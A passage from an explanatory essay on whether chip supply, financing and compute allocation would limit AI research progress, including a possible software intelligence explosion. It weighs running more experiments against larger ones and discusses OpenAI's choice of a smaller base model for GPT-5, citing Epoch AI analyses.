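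Money could become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic has already committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

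These limits would hardly matter in a software intelligence explosion that lasted only months, because few of the chips labs ordered at the start would arrive before it ended. Higher demand would mostly raise the price of existing chips. One lab could still outbid others for them, as Anthropic did when it rented a whole data center from its rival xAI, but the industry's total stock would be nearly fixed.

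### More experiments or larger ones

A lab that saves compute on each experiment can run more experiments or larger ones. If it makes experiments four times as efficient but also trains a final model with four times as much compute, near-frontier experiments grow fourfold too, so the lab can run no more of them than before. The lab gets a better model, but the shortage that Whitfill and Wu describe has not eased.

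With a fixed stock of chips, this can't go on for long. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that share, a lab could make its final runs at most ten times larger without spending more time on them, and that would leave no compute for experiments. Well before that point, the lab would do better to stop enlarging its models and run more experiments.

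Running 1% more experiments takes as much compute as making every experiment 1% larger, so a lab should spend saved compute on more experiments for as long as that speeds up its research more than larger experiments would. Adding experiments helps more when the lab can extrapolate better from small runs and when it has many good ideas to test. Automated researchers might supply those ideas, although the agents in METR's speedrun study mostly tried small changes to settings. Larger experiments are more useful when methods work only in large models.

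Deadlines also matter, because a larger run on the same chips takes longer. Epoch AI believes this is partly why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model. Applying the new techniques at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the time or compute for, and rivals were already ahead in coding. Small models also cost less to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this affected the decision. It expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once the company had learned to use the techniques at scale and more of its data centers had opened.
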